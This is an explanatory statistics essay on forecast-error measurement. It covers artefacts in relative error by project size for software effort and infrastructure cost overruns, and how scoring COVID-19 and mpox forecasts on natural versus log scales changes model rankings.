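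### When sorting by forecast also misleads

Sorting by forecast works in the six-project example because the actual hours scatter around the forecasts. If the forecasts scatter around the actual hours instead, sorting by forecast can mislead. Suppose six projects took 100, 100, 200, 200, 400 and 400 hours, and an estimator forecast half the actual hours for one project in each pair and double for the other. Average MRE is then 75% at every level of actual effort, but it rises from 50% for the lowest forecasts to 100% for the highest, which are high partly because the estimator guessed too high.

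Real forecasts may contain some of this noise, particularly those people make by judgment. This is less of a problem for a regression on the data it was fitted to, because least squares makes the log errors uncorrelated with the log forecasts. On new projects, the two may be correlated.

A measure of size fixed before work begins, such as function points, avoids both problems because neither the estimator's guess nor luck during the project affects it. If a model's only input is function points and its predicted effort rises with them, sorting projects by function points gives the same order as sorting them by forecast.

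Problems with the records can also create a trend. In *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (2025), Magne Jørgensen lists selection bias and errors in measuring actual cost among the influences on observed estimation error. Suppose a firm forecasts 100 hours for a project that takes 100, but the staff record only 50. The project's MRE rises from 0% to 100%, and the project moves into a smaller category of actual effort, which strengthens the negative correlation.

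Selection can distort even a plot of percentage error against forecasts. If a firm recorded only projects that took at least 200 hours, the first two-way example would lose its projects of 50 and 100 hours. The remaining projects with forecasts of 100 and 200 hours would all be underestimates with an MRE of 50%, while the average for forecasts of 400 hours would still be 75%. Percentage error would seem to increase with size because projects with smaller forecasts entered the data set only if they overran.

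### How to test for constant relative error

A correlation between MRE and forecast effort gives a yes-or-no answer at best. It is more informative to estimate g itself. If the standard deviation of actual effort is c · F^g, each absolute error equals c · F^g times a random factor, which can be written as |z|. Taking logs gives:

ln |A − F| = ln c + g · ln F + ln |z|

An analyst can therefore regress the log of the absolute error on the log of the forecast and take the slope as g. A slope of 1 means that the percentage error stays constant as projects get larger, and a lower slope means that it falls. In the six-project example, doubling the forecast doubles both errors, so the slope is 1.

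Using actual effort on the right-hand side would reintroduce the artefact. The slope would be 0.7 in the example and about 0.77 in the Finnish setting, although the true g is 1 in both. An analyst would wrongly conclude that large projects are easier to predict in relative terms.

Before running the regression, the analyst should check whether u averages close to zero at every forecast level. If a model systematically underestimates large projects, their absolute errors will be large even if the outcomes hardly vary around their true level, and the regression will overstate g. The right response would be to refit the model with a different exponent, since the problem lies in the forecasts, not the criterion.

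The spread should be checked separately, because the shape of the errors can change with project size even when the slope is 1 on average. One simple way is to divide the projects into three groups by forecast and compare the quartiles of u in each. If percentage error does not depend on size and the middle half of small projects falls within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast, the middle half of large projects should too. Log ratios work better here than MRE, which cannot exceed 100% for an underestimate and so makes bad and terrible underestimates look similar.

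*Heteroscedasticity*, part of the manual for the statistical software SAS, describes two formal tests for unequal variance in the residuals of a fitted model: White's test and a modified Breusch–Pagan test. These tests will tend to reject equal variance in errors measured in hours whenever g is above zero, so a rejection doesn't show whether g is 1. Applying them to the log ratios tests whether relative error is constant.

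These options correspond to the two general approaches to unequal variance that Ruppert describes, which are to transform the data until the variance is constant or to model how the variance changes. Myrtveit and colleagues tried something similar on the Finnish data. They plotted log effort against log function points, and the scatter looked reasonably even. They also fitted a straight line in the original units with an error proportional to function points, and found no improvement over the log model. Both models assume that the spread grows in proportion to size or nearly so, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether g is 1 or, for example, 0.7. Myrtveit and colleagues describe the evidence for multiplicative error in this data set as weak, though they say that studies of other software data support it.

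A few lucky forecasts can pull the log regression line down, because a miss of 1 hour has a log error of 0, while a miss of 100 hours has a log error of 4.6. The log error is undefined for a forecast that is exactly right. If errors are normally distributed, a maximum-likelihood fit of the same variance model needs about 60% fewer projects to match the log regression's precision, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

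### What samples of this size can detect

Failing to find a correlation is informative only if the sample was large enough to reveal one. The table gives rough figures for the log regression, assuming every data set has the same noise and range of forecasts as the Finnish one. The last column is the chance of rejecting g = 1 at the 5% level if the true value is 0.5.

| Projects | Data set of that size | 95% interval for g | Chance of detecting g = 0.5 |
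|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Kemerer | ±0.8 | 23% |
| 24 | Albrecht | ±0.6 | 37% |
| 38 | Finnish | ±0.5 | 55% |
| 81 | Desharnais | ±0.3 | 88% |

With 15 projects, an analyst would miss even a large departure from constant relative error about three times out of four. A smaller departure would be hard to detect in any of these data sets. An analyst would need about 390 projects to have an 80% chance of distinguishing g = 0.8 from g = 1, and a typical software data set contains far fewer.

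If g were 0.8, the relative spread would fall by more than half from the smallest Finnish project to the largest, which took 50 times as many hours. A MAPE calculated mostly from small projects would then greatly overstate the percentage error for large ones.

Pooling the four data sets in the table, with a separate intercept for each, would narrow the interval to about ±0.2. That would rule out g = 0.5 if the pooled estimate were close to 1, though pooling assumes that g is the same in all four. The five flat plots from 2003 are therefore reasonable evidence that percentage error does not change drastically with project size, but they can't establish that it is constant.

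A separate study, Jørgensen's *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias*, provides a little more support. Jørgensen collected data on 49 tasks at a Norwegian web-development company, where project leaders and developers made the estimates themselves. Estimated effort ranged from 6 to 700 hours, and the average MRE was 27%. Jørgensen considered nine variables that might explain MRE, including the log of estimated effort.

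Project size explained almost none of the variance in MRE. The best five-variable model excluded size and explained 20.0% of the variance. Adding size, measured as the log of estimated effort, raised this to 20.5%, but the percentage adjusted for the number of variables fell from 10.7% to 9.1%. The final model contained only the estimator's role, whether the estimator took part in the work, and whether the customer's priority was delivery time. Using balanced relative error or the absolute log ratio instead of MRE did not produce better models.

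The study used estimated effort, so it avoids the artefact in the two conference papers, although erratic human estimates could create the opposite trend. Jørgensen warns that the analysis covers too few tasks to rule out an effect of the variables omitted from the model. He also mentions a claim by the consultancy Standish Group that estimates became more accurate between 1994 and 1998 mainly because projects became smaller. This would imply that larger projects have larger relative errors, the reverse of what the conference papers found.

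### Reporting accuracy by size group

The 2003 result removes most of the case for reporting a separate MAPE for small, medium and large projects, grouped by actual effort. Separate figures would make sense if small projects really had larger percentage errors. In the six-project example, grouping by actual effort would give a MAPE of 100% for projects under 200 hours and 50% for projects over 200 hours. A manager with a new forecast of 100 hours might then expect an error of 100%, although the average error for such forecasts is 75%.

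The manager also couldn't use the groups properly, because nobody knows which one a project belongs to until it is finished. Groups based on forecast effort or function points do not have this problem. They show how far off a forecast of a given size is likely to be, which is what a manager would want to know.

In small samples, however, grouping makes the MAPEs imprecise. Dividing the 38 Finnish projects into three groups leaves about 13 in each. With s = 0.79, the MAPE of a group that size has an expected value of 78% and a standard error of about 30 percentage points. One group could easily have a MAPE of 50% and another 110% by chance, and a reader might mistake the difference for an effect of size. For most software data sets, a single estimate of g with its interval would be more useful than three separate MAPEs, because it uses all the projects and shows how uncertain the estimate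 is.

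## Cost overruns: why studies disagree about large projects

Stensrud and colleagues tested the size of the relative error but not its direction. Whoever pays for a project usually cares about one direction, so researchers on construction, transport and IT projects report the percentage overrun, which is the final cost minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. In terms of the log ratio u, this equals e^(−u) − 1. It is the relative error used in MMER, with its sign kept, so a project can finish at most 100% under its estimate, but an overrun has no upper limit.

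*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) includes an extreme case, a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The overrun is about 28,000% of the budget, while the MRE, which divides by the final cost, would be 99.6%. In a sample of nearly 4,700 projects, this one raises the average overrun by about 6 percentage points.

### Estimated cost, final cost and the direction of the trend

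In a 2012 review, Jørgensen and colleagues traced the conflict between overrun studies to how they measured project size. Studies that used actual cost systematically reported larger percentage overruns for larger projects, while studies that used estimated cost reported smaller ones or no difference. Of 13 studies on the question, all seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that larger tasks were underestimated more. Those that used the prediction or the budget found little or no such effect.

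Transport research has several examples of the second kind. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, measured size by forecast cost for two reasons. The decision to build depends on the forecast, and actual cost is part of the overrun, so the two are statistically confounded. They had forecast and actual costs for 131 projects. Overruns had no significant relation to size for roads (p = 0.33) or railways (p = 0.50). For bridges and tunnels the relation was nearly significant (p = 0.085), and it became significant (p = 0.022) once they removed two outliers. A tenfold increase in forecast cost was then associated with an extra 23 percentage points of overrun. The evidence is modest, because only one of the three relations was significant, and only after outliers were removed.

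*Different Cost Performance* (2013) found that overruns fell slightly as estimated cost rose across 76 Dutch projects, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.28), and size explained only 1.6% of the variance. *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects* (Lundberg, Jenpanitsub and Pyddoke, 2011) found much higher overruns on projects below 100 million kronor than on large ones. Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen found the reverse for Norwegian oil and gas projects, where larger investments had larger overruns. Osmundsen has suggested that such results are special cases of one non-linear relation, in which overruns rise for the largest projects because they require coordinating many subprojects.

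### How noise produces both patterns

Flyvbjerg and colleagues were right that actual cost is part of the overrun, but so is forecast cost, which is its denominator.

Suppose every project has an underlying size. The estimate differs from it because of the estimator's error, and the final cost differs from it because of luck during the work. Both errors are multiplicative, average zero on the log scale, and are independent of each other and of size. Estimates are then unbiased at every size, but sorting projects by final cost or by estimate still creates trends, as it does with MRE, because bad luck is more common among projects with a high final cost and overestimates are more common among those with a high estimate.

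Let V be the variance of log size, L the variance of luck and E the variance of the estimator's error, all on the log scale. The log of final cost divided by estimate equals luck minus the estimator's error. Regressing it on log size, as measured by each cost, gives:

slope by final cost = L / (V + L)

slope by estimate = −E / (V + E)

With V = 1 and L = E = 0.25, the slopes are +0.2 and −0.2. The same projects then show these typical overruns:

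| Size relative to the middle | Sorted by final cost | Sorted by estimate | Sorted by underlying size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −37% | +58% | 0% |
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 times | +58% | −37% | 0% |

A flat plot of overruns against estimates can therefore hide a real bias. In this setting, noise in the estimates would exactly cancel a 78% rise in the ratio of final cost to estimate with every tenfold increase in underlying size. Such noise makes overruns appear to fall as estimated cost rises, so it cannot explain an increase like the one for bridges and tunnels. It could explain the Swedish result if Lundberg and colleagues grouped projects by budget.

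Sorting projects by estimated cost still shows how much projects with a given estimate usually overrun, whatever causes the trend. Testing whether people underestimate large jobs, however, requires a measure of size other than estimated or actual cost.

The measured overrun also depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish transport projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average when a project moved from early to late planning, but final costs were about 7% above the estimate at the go-ahead decision. If a data set used early estimates for large projects and late estimates for small ones, large projects would appear to overrun more even if costs developed identically in both groups.

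Eliasson also describes a winner's curse, in which choosing projects on uncertain estimates produces overruns even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose all candidate projects would cost 100, half are estimated at 80 and half at 120, and the agency funds only those estimated below 100. Every funded project overruns by 25%. With estimates of 60 and 140, the overrun would be 67%. If estimates for large projects are less certain, this selection could make large projects overrun more even if the estimators aren't optimistic.

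### The same reversal in economies of scale

Software researchers had the same problem when they asked whether large systems take more or less effort per unit of size. They usually fit effort = a · size^b on the log scale. An exponent below 1 suggests an economy of scale, and one above 1 suggests a diseconomy. In Dolado's survey of 12 studies, the exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight were below 1, although many practitioners believe that large systems are disproportionately expensive.

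Jørgensen and Kitchenham (2012), in *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models*, argue that predicting size from effort would most likely have led researchers to the opposite conclusion. If r is the correlation between log effort and log size, the exponent from the usual regression of log effort on log size equals r² times the exponent implied by the reverse regression, so the two agree only if the correlation is perfect.

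In a simulation of 3,000 projects, true effort exactly equaled true size, so the correct exponent was 1. After random measurement error with a standard deviation of 10% was added to both, the correlation fell to 0.80, the usual regression gave an exponent of 0.80, and the reversed one implied 1.25. Across ten real data sets, every significant departure from 1 was an economy of scale under the usual regression and a diseconomy under the reversed one. One data set changed from a significant economy to a significant diseconomy when the regression was reversed.

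Leaving out projects by effort makes the problem worse. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham dropped the quarter of simulated projects with the least effort, the usual exponent fell from 0.79 to 0.55. When they also dropped the quarter with the most effort, it fell to 0.32. Real data sets often have such a cut-off. In one, the company tracked jobs under 200 hours separately.

Together, the two regressions can still put limits on how overruns vary with size. An analyst can regress log final cost on log estimate, then reverse the regression and invert its slope. The true exponent lies between the two results if the estimator's error and luck are unrelated to each other and to underlying size. This assumption would fail if a team trimmed the work to fit its budget, because its luck would then depend on the estimate. With the variances used for the table of overruns, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, so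 the ratio of final cost to estimate could do anything from fall 37% to rise 78% for each tenfold increase in size. If the logs of the two costs had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.98, the range would shrink to about 5% either way.

### Experiments on small tasks

Experiments avoid both artefacts because the researcher sets the size of the task. They suggest that underestimation increases with size, and Jørgensen and colleagues regard this evidence as more robust than that from the observational studies. In one experiment, participants predicted how long they would need to count the sheets in stacks of paper, and they were more optimistic about the larger stacks.

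What counts as large depends on context. In another experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and tried to reproduce its duration by pressing a key. When the durations ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds, their reproductions of the 847-millisecond duration were too short. A week later, the durations ranged from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and their reproductions of the same duration were too long.

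The wording of the question also affects estimates. According to The Psychologist, experiments by Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) suggest that people judge small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large. When asked how long a short task will take, people therefore tend to overestimate the time, but when asked how much work they can do in a short period, they tend to overestimate the work. Students expected to read four pages in 5 minutes but only ten in 30 minutes.

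Pulling predictions towards the middle can also be sensible. An estimator with only vague information about a task will make smaller errors on average by staying close to the usual figure for such tasks, even though this underestimates large tasks. If the adjustment is exactly right, overruns show no trend with the estimate but rise with the task's underlying size. The flat results for estimated cost and the rising results from experiments could therefore both be correct, even if the estimators made no error of judgment.

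These tasks took seconds or minutes. They involved no contractors, changes of scope or political approval, so they provide little evidence of how far a billion-euro project will overrun.

### Size in megawatts

Physical capacity measures a project's size independently of its estimated and final costs. Random error in such a measure normally only weakens a trend, whereas error in either cost can create one. Error in the size measure can also create a trend if estimators price the project from the same faulty measurement. This could happen with function points, which measure the size of software. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a study in which pairs of raters differed by a median of 12% on the same software. If estimators relied on such a count, an overcount would raise both the measured size and the estimate, and overruns would again seem to fall with size.

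A 2025 study by Sovacool and Ryu used the capacities of 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Hurley, writing for Boston University, reports that projects above 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of cost escalation. That threshold is about two and a half times the projects' average capacity.

The result supports a size effect, but technology could account for much of it. Nuclear plants, which tend to be large, overran by 102.5% on average, while solar projects often finished below their expected cost. An earlier study by Sovacool and colleagues separated the technologies. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, it found that larger size meant larger overruns only for hydroelectric dams. Nuclear plants overran at every size, and larger thermal, wind, solar and transmission projects had smaller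 overruns. Pooling transport projects could also make an effect of project type look like an effect of size. In the sample of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, roads were generally the smallest projects and had an average overrun of 20%, compared with 34% for bridges and tunnels and 45% for railways.

Power Magazine reports that the 662 energy projects together cost 66% more than their budgets, while the average overrun per project was 40.6%. The first figure is an average of the project percentages weighted by budget, so it can exceed the second only if projects with larger budgets tended to have larger percentage overruns. Noise in the budgets would have had the opposite effect, because a budget that is too low makes the percentage overrun larger.

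English road schemes show the opposite pattern. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) examined all 138 major schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme overran by 2.4%, yet the total cost was below budget. Chapman favours the median as the typical value, and a few large overruns usually put the mean above it, so the schemes with larger budgets probably had lower percentage overruns. Since one total rose and the other fell, a single rule for all kinds of projects seems unlikely.

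### What the mix of sizes does to a ranking

If bias changes with size, the order of two models can depend on how many large projects the test set contains. Suppose Model X is unbiased for small projects but forecasts large ones 33% below their typical final cost, and its log errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. Model Y is unbiased at every size, but its log errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. With lognormal errors, the expected scores are:

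| Criterion | X, small projects | X, large projects | Y, all projects | X ranks first if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Under 44% are large |
| MMER | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.34 | Under 27% are large |
| MAPE | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.34 | Always |

If 35% of the projects in a test set were large, X would rank first on squared log error and Y would rank first on MMER. X ranks first on MAPE whatever the share of large projects, because MAPE penalises low forecasts so lightly that X's bias on large projects adds less to the error than Y's extra noise does.

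A difference in relative spread between small and large projects can also reverse a ranking, even when neither model's bias depends on project size. Suppose the standard deviation of log cost around its median is 0.6 for small projects and 0.3 for large ones. One model always forecasts the median, and another forecasts 20% less. The lower forecast has the better expected MAPE on small projects, 46% against 54%, and is slightly worse on large ones, 26% against 25%. It would rank first overall unless at least about nine in ten test projects were large.

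A firm can reduce this dependence by weighting the test projects to match the sizes it expects to forecast. It should again define size by a measure available before work starts, because a group of large projects chosen by final cost would favour a model that forecasts too high.

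## COVID-19 forecasts scored on the natural and the log scale

The mix of large and small values matters even more in epidemics, where a forecaster may predict 10 cases for one week and 100,000 for another. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, examined how much this mix affects model rankings. They took forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many research teams, and scored each one on the reported counts (the natural scale) and again after taking logs of the forecast and the outcome (the log scale).

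The comparison covers seven models that predicted both cases and deaths in 32 European countries, one to four weeks ahead, on at least 46 dates. The outcomes span 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022. Bosse and colleagues dropped about 13% of the observations as data anomalies. They also dropped a few wildly wrong forecasts that had an excessive influence on the averages. These made up less than 0.2% of any model's forecasts, and they note that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep them.

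### Scoring a set of quantiles

Each Hub forecast consists of 23 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard for probabilistic epidemic forecasts, gives each quantile a penalty and averages the penalties. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome A, the penalty is:

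- 2τ · (A − q) if the outcome is above the quantile
- 2(1 − τ) · (q − A) if it is not

A lower score is better. At the 90% level, each case by which the outcome exceeds the predicted quantile adds nine times as much to the score as each case by which it falls short, because the forecaster said an outcome above the quantile was unlikely.

Suppose a forecast has only three quantiles, 50, 100 and 200 cases, and 300 cases occur:

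| Quantile | Forecast | Penalty, natural scale | Penalty, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 0.2 × 250 = 50 | 0.2 × 1.79 = 0.36 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.0 × 200 = 200 | 1.0 × 1.10 = 1.10 |
| 90% | 200 | 1.8 × 100 = 180 | 1.8 × 0.41 = 0.73 |
| WIS (average) | | 143 | 0.73 |

An equivalent formula splits the score into dispersion, which measures the width of the forecast's intervals, and penalties for overprediction and underprediction. Here dispersion accounts for 10 of the 143 points and underprediction for the other 133.

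If all four numbers were 100 times as large, the natural-scale score would be 14,333 and the log-scale score would still be 0.73. For a forecast that gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error on the natural scale and the absolute log ratio, |u|, on the log scale. The WIS also approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the same idea to a complete probability distribution.

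### Large countries and epidemic peaks

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* reports a mean WIS on the natural scale of 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths, so an average over both would depend almost entirely on the case scores. On the log scale, the means were 0.27 and 0.23. The standard deviation of the natural-scale case scores was 3.4 times their mean, so a small number of very high scores had a large influence on the average. On the log scale, the standard deviation of the case scores was about equal to their mean.

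Many of those high scores come from epidemic peaks. In Germany, the Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted models, kept predicting growth in May 2022 when cases were already falling. This added a lot to its natural-scale score but much less to its log-scale score. In July 2021, the ensemble missed the start of a rise from low numbers. The absolute error was small, so only the log scale penalised it heavily.

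On the natural scale, overestimating the growth rate also produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a country's cases stay at 1,000 a week for four weeks. One model predicts that cases will shrink at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week, and another predicts that they will grow at that rate. Their forecasts for the fourth week are 449 and 2,226, with absolute errors of 551 and 1,226. Both have an absolute log error of 0.8, which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the four weeks. Bosse and colleagues regard this link to the growth rate as a main advantage of the log scale, because epidemics grow or shrink exponentially and modellers are often trying to predict the growth rate.

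### The target stays the same

Computing the WIS on the log scale keeps the same target, unlike switching from squared error to squared log error. Taking logs preserves the order of the outcomes, so the 90% quantile of log cases is the log of the 90% quantile of cases. A team that knew the true distribution would therefore get the best expected score on both scales by submitting the same 23 quantiles.

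Rankings of imperfect forecasts can differ between the natural and log scales, mainly because the two scales weight forecast targets differently. A country with 100,000 expected cases may dominate the average score on the natural scale but count about as much as any other country on the log scale. For a single target, the log scale also penalizes overestimates less, relative to underestimates, than the natural scale does.

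This second effect can reverse the ranking of two models on a single forecast. Bosse and colleagues compare two forecasts with a mean of 10 cases, one much more spread out than the other. If the outcome is far above 10, the wider forecast scores better on the natural scale but worse on the log scale, because it also gave a high probability to very small numbers, which are far from the outcome in relative terms. Bosse and colleagues describe this example as somewhat constructed. In the Hub data, rankings on individual forecasts were mostly the same on both scales.

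*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that using a score to support decisions is questionable if a smooth transformation of the outcome can reverse how the score ranks two forecasts. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It avoids this problem because changing the scale leaves the difference between two models' scores unchanged.

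However, the logarithmic score doesn't measure how far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* gives an example with two forecasts, F with a mean of 60 and G with a mean of 80, and an outcome of 190. F has the better logarithmic score because its upper tail is slightly heavier, but G has the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G would have been more useful.

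The logarithmic score is also impractical for the Hubs, because 23 quantiles do not specify the probability of any particular outcome beyond the outermost ones. With more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% interval. The objection still shows that anyone who uses the WIS has to choose a scale and justify it.

The choice between these two scores may matter less in practice than the examples suggest. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* found a correlation of 0.93 between the WIS and the negative logarithmic score across counties for the ensemble forecast. The exact order of the models changed with the score, but the broad tiers changed little.

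### Choosing a transformation that evens out the scores

To give each forecast a similar influence on the average score, the analyst needs a scale on which the typical score does not depend on the size of the outcome. Statisticians call such a change of scale a variance-stabilising transformation.

Even a perfect forecast has a positive expected score, because the outcome is uncertain. If the outcome is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ / √π, or about 0.56σ. A transformation h multiplies small deviations around the mean μ by its slope h′(μ), so the standard deviation becomes approximately h′(μ) · σ. The slope is 1 / μ for the logarithm and 1 / (2√μ) for the square root. The expected score is therefore approximately constant under the log when the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, and under the square root when the variance is proportional to the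 mean, as in a Poisson distribution.

This table shows how many times as high the expected score is at a mean of 10,000 as at a mean of 100:

| How the spread grows | Natural scale | Square root | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation proportional to mean (g = 1) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Variance proportional to mean (g = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the log transformation overcorrects, giving small outcomes ten times the weight of large ones. For other values of the size exponent g below 1, the same reasoning gives the transformation x^(1 − g).

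Real counts can follow both patterns. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + μ²/10. At small means the first term dominates, so the counts behave like Poisson counts, while at large means the standard deviation approaches 32% of the mean. The log transformation therefore stabilises the scores for large outcomes but gives small ones higher scores.

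Bosse and colleagues regressed the log of the WIS on the log of the forecast median to find out which pattern the Hub data follow. The slope plays the same role as g in the regression for software projects, and a slope of 1 would suit the log transformation. They estimated slopes of 0.84 to 0.88 for cases and 0.83 to 0.89 for deaths, depending on the horizon. Scores therefore grew slightly less than in proportion to the numbers forecast.

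Their fitted lines for case forecasts two weeks ahead imply these typical scores:

| Scale | Forecast median 1,000 | Forecast median 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 335 | 19,000 | 57 |
| Square root | 6.1 | 52 | 8.6 |
| Log | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Of the scales compared, the log comes closest to weighting outcomes equally, though it gives somewhat more weight to small ones. Raising outcomes to a power of about 0.12 should come closer still, but errors on that scale would be hard to interpret, whereas a log error is nearly a percentage error.

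These regressions are better evidence on how relative error varies with size than the software data sets, because each uses a few thousand forecasts rather than a few dozen projects. They also sort by forecast, which avoids the artefact that sorting by outcome creates. However, neighbouring weeks and countries are not independent, and the slope measures how the scores grow, which depends on the models' mistakes as well as on the variance of the outcomes. If models tend to do worse at high case numbers, for instance because those occur near turning points, the slope would overstate g.

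### How far the rankings changed

Bosse and colleagues ranked the models by relative skill. They divided each model's score by that of every other model, using only the forecasts both had made, and took the geometric mean of the model's ratios. A typical model gets 1, and lower is better.

The models' relative skill scores differed considerably between the natural and log scales, and agreed less at longer horizons. The ensemble still ranked first on both scales, for cases and for deaths. Model rankings on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, so the overall ranking changed mainly because the two scales weighted those forecasts differently in the average.

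Switching from the natural to the log scale changed the rankings for cases most for two models. ILM-EKF ranked higher because the log scale penalised its overshooting less. The Hub's simple baseline model ranked lower because its forecasts often gave a substantial probability to zero cases, which made its intervals extremely wide on the log scale. The baseline also ranked lower for deaths, apparently for the same reason.

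The ensemble scored best on both scales, so the choice of scale made no difference here for someone who wants a single forecast to follow. It matters more to a modelling team checking whether its model beats the baseline, or to an organiser deciding which models to include.

### Zeros and the added constant

The log of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added a constant, a = 1, to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. The constant has little effect on the logs of outcomes above about 5a and a negligible effect above 50a. For smaller outcomes, it partly determines the weighting.

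This table shows how the scale and the constant change the relative penalties for two forecasts that are both half the actual value:

| Scale | Forecast 2, actual 4 | Forecast 200, actual 400 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Square root | 0.59 | 5.86 | 10 |
| Log, a = 10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Log, a = 1 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Log, a = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

In the Hub data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the largest weight. A constant of ten times the median count gave weights close to those of the natural scale. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting each country's average score under several constants and choosing the constant whose weighting matches the user's priorities.

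The constant also determines how heavily the score penalizes a model for including zero in its intervals. On the log scale with a = 1, an interval from 0 to 50 cases has a width of 3.9, and one from 20 to 50 has a width of 0.9. With a = 10, the widths are 1.8 and 0.7. The baseline model had zeros in some of its 50% intervals for German cases in July 2021. The size of the penalty for these depends heavily on a constant that Bosse and colleagues chose partly by convention, though they acknowledge that one could argue the forecasts were poor and deserved to be penalized. The baseline's fall in the rankings is therefore weaker evidence than the improvement of ILM-EKF, whose overshoots mostly involved larger numbers, which the constant affects less.

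### Do health officials care about absolute or relative misses?

Bosse and colleagues respond to the argument that larger outbreaks should count for more by saying that officials may care particularly about when numbers start to rise from a low level, and that the natural scale gives those weeks little weight. They recommend reporting scores on both scales or combining them in a weighted sum. They say that modellers should ask officials what they want, and make no assumptions about it themselves.

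The better scale probably depends on the decision the forecast informs. For a hospital network staffing beds, the harm from a bad forecast depends on how many beds it is short, so the natural scale fits. An agency that uses forecasts as an early warning needs to know whether cases will double while the numbers are still small, which suits the log scale.

Some users may want to treat countries equally but still emphasise peaks. Dividing forecasts and outcomes by population would remove most of the effect of country size while keeping the differences between quiet and busy weeks. Unlike dividing by the outcome, as MAPE does, it would not change which forecast has the best expected score.

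Taking logs of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them preserves forecasters' incentive to report what they believe, but taking logs of the scores does not. Bosse and colleagues show this with a lognormal outcome whose true log standard deviation is 1. A forecaster who overconfidently reports 0.9 gets the lowest, and therefore best, average log CRPS.

Recent forecast evaluations show how easily logging the counts before scoring can be confused with logging the scores. The *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), scored log-transformed hospital admissions and cited Bosse and colleagues. It also describes relative WIS as the geometric mean of a model's scores compared with the geometric mean of the baseline's. A geometric mean averages the logs of the scores, so if CDC applied it to individual forecasts, the result would slightly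 favour overconfident models, even though the admissions were correctly logged first. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, adopts what it calls FluSight's log convention but takes the log of the ratio between the model's WIS and the baseline's. Unlike logging the counts, this does not put small and large counts on a relative scale. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* refers to a "log transformed relative Weighted Interval Score", which could describe either procedure.

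### Mpox and COVID-19 evaluations from 2026

In *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, Green, Overton and colleagues (2026) report scores on both the natural and the log scale. They tested five models on the 2022 mpox outbreaks in five cities and on three kinds of simulated epidemic, and scored predictions for the fourth week ahead with the CRPS. One model extrapolates recent case numbers as a random walk. The other four predict the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, each using a different assumption about how it will change.

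| Model | Barcelona, natural | Barcelona, log | Madrid, natural | Madrid, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped decline over time | 83 | 0.30 | 56 | 0.37 |
| Random walk with downward drift | 158 | 0.47 | 57 | 0.30 |
| Decline as infections accumulate | 137 | 0.36 | 265 | 0.78 |
| Random walk in case numbers | 119 | 0.49 | 88 | 0.38 |
| Random walk without drift | 970 | 1.57 | 474 | 0.89 |

In Barcelona, the random walk in case numbers falls from second place on the natural scale to fourth on the log scale. In Madrid, the top two models swap places, though they were almost tied on the natural scale. The ranking changes in six of the eight settings, but the winner changes only in Madrid. Each column covers a single city, so differences in country size play no role, and changing the scale shifts weight between quiet and busy phases of the same outbreak.

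The model with the S-shaped decline ranks first on both scales in four of the five cities, which supports it more strongly than ranking first on one scale would. The order of the other models in any one city is less reliable. Green and colleagues say they added the simulations because individual epidemics provide too few trajectories to distinguish reliably between forecasting approaches.

Australia's COVID-19 forecasts show why an evaluator might prefer the log scale. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases in eight states and territories between July 2020 and December 2022. The country had almost no local transmission for much of the early period, and reported only 874 cases in the eight months to June 2021, or about one every two days per state or territory.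 Large waves followed in 2022, so an average score over the whole period on the natural scale would depend almost entirely on that year.

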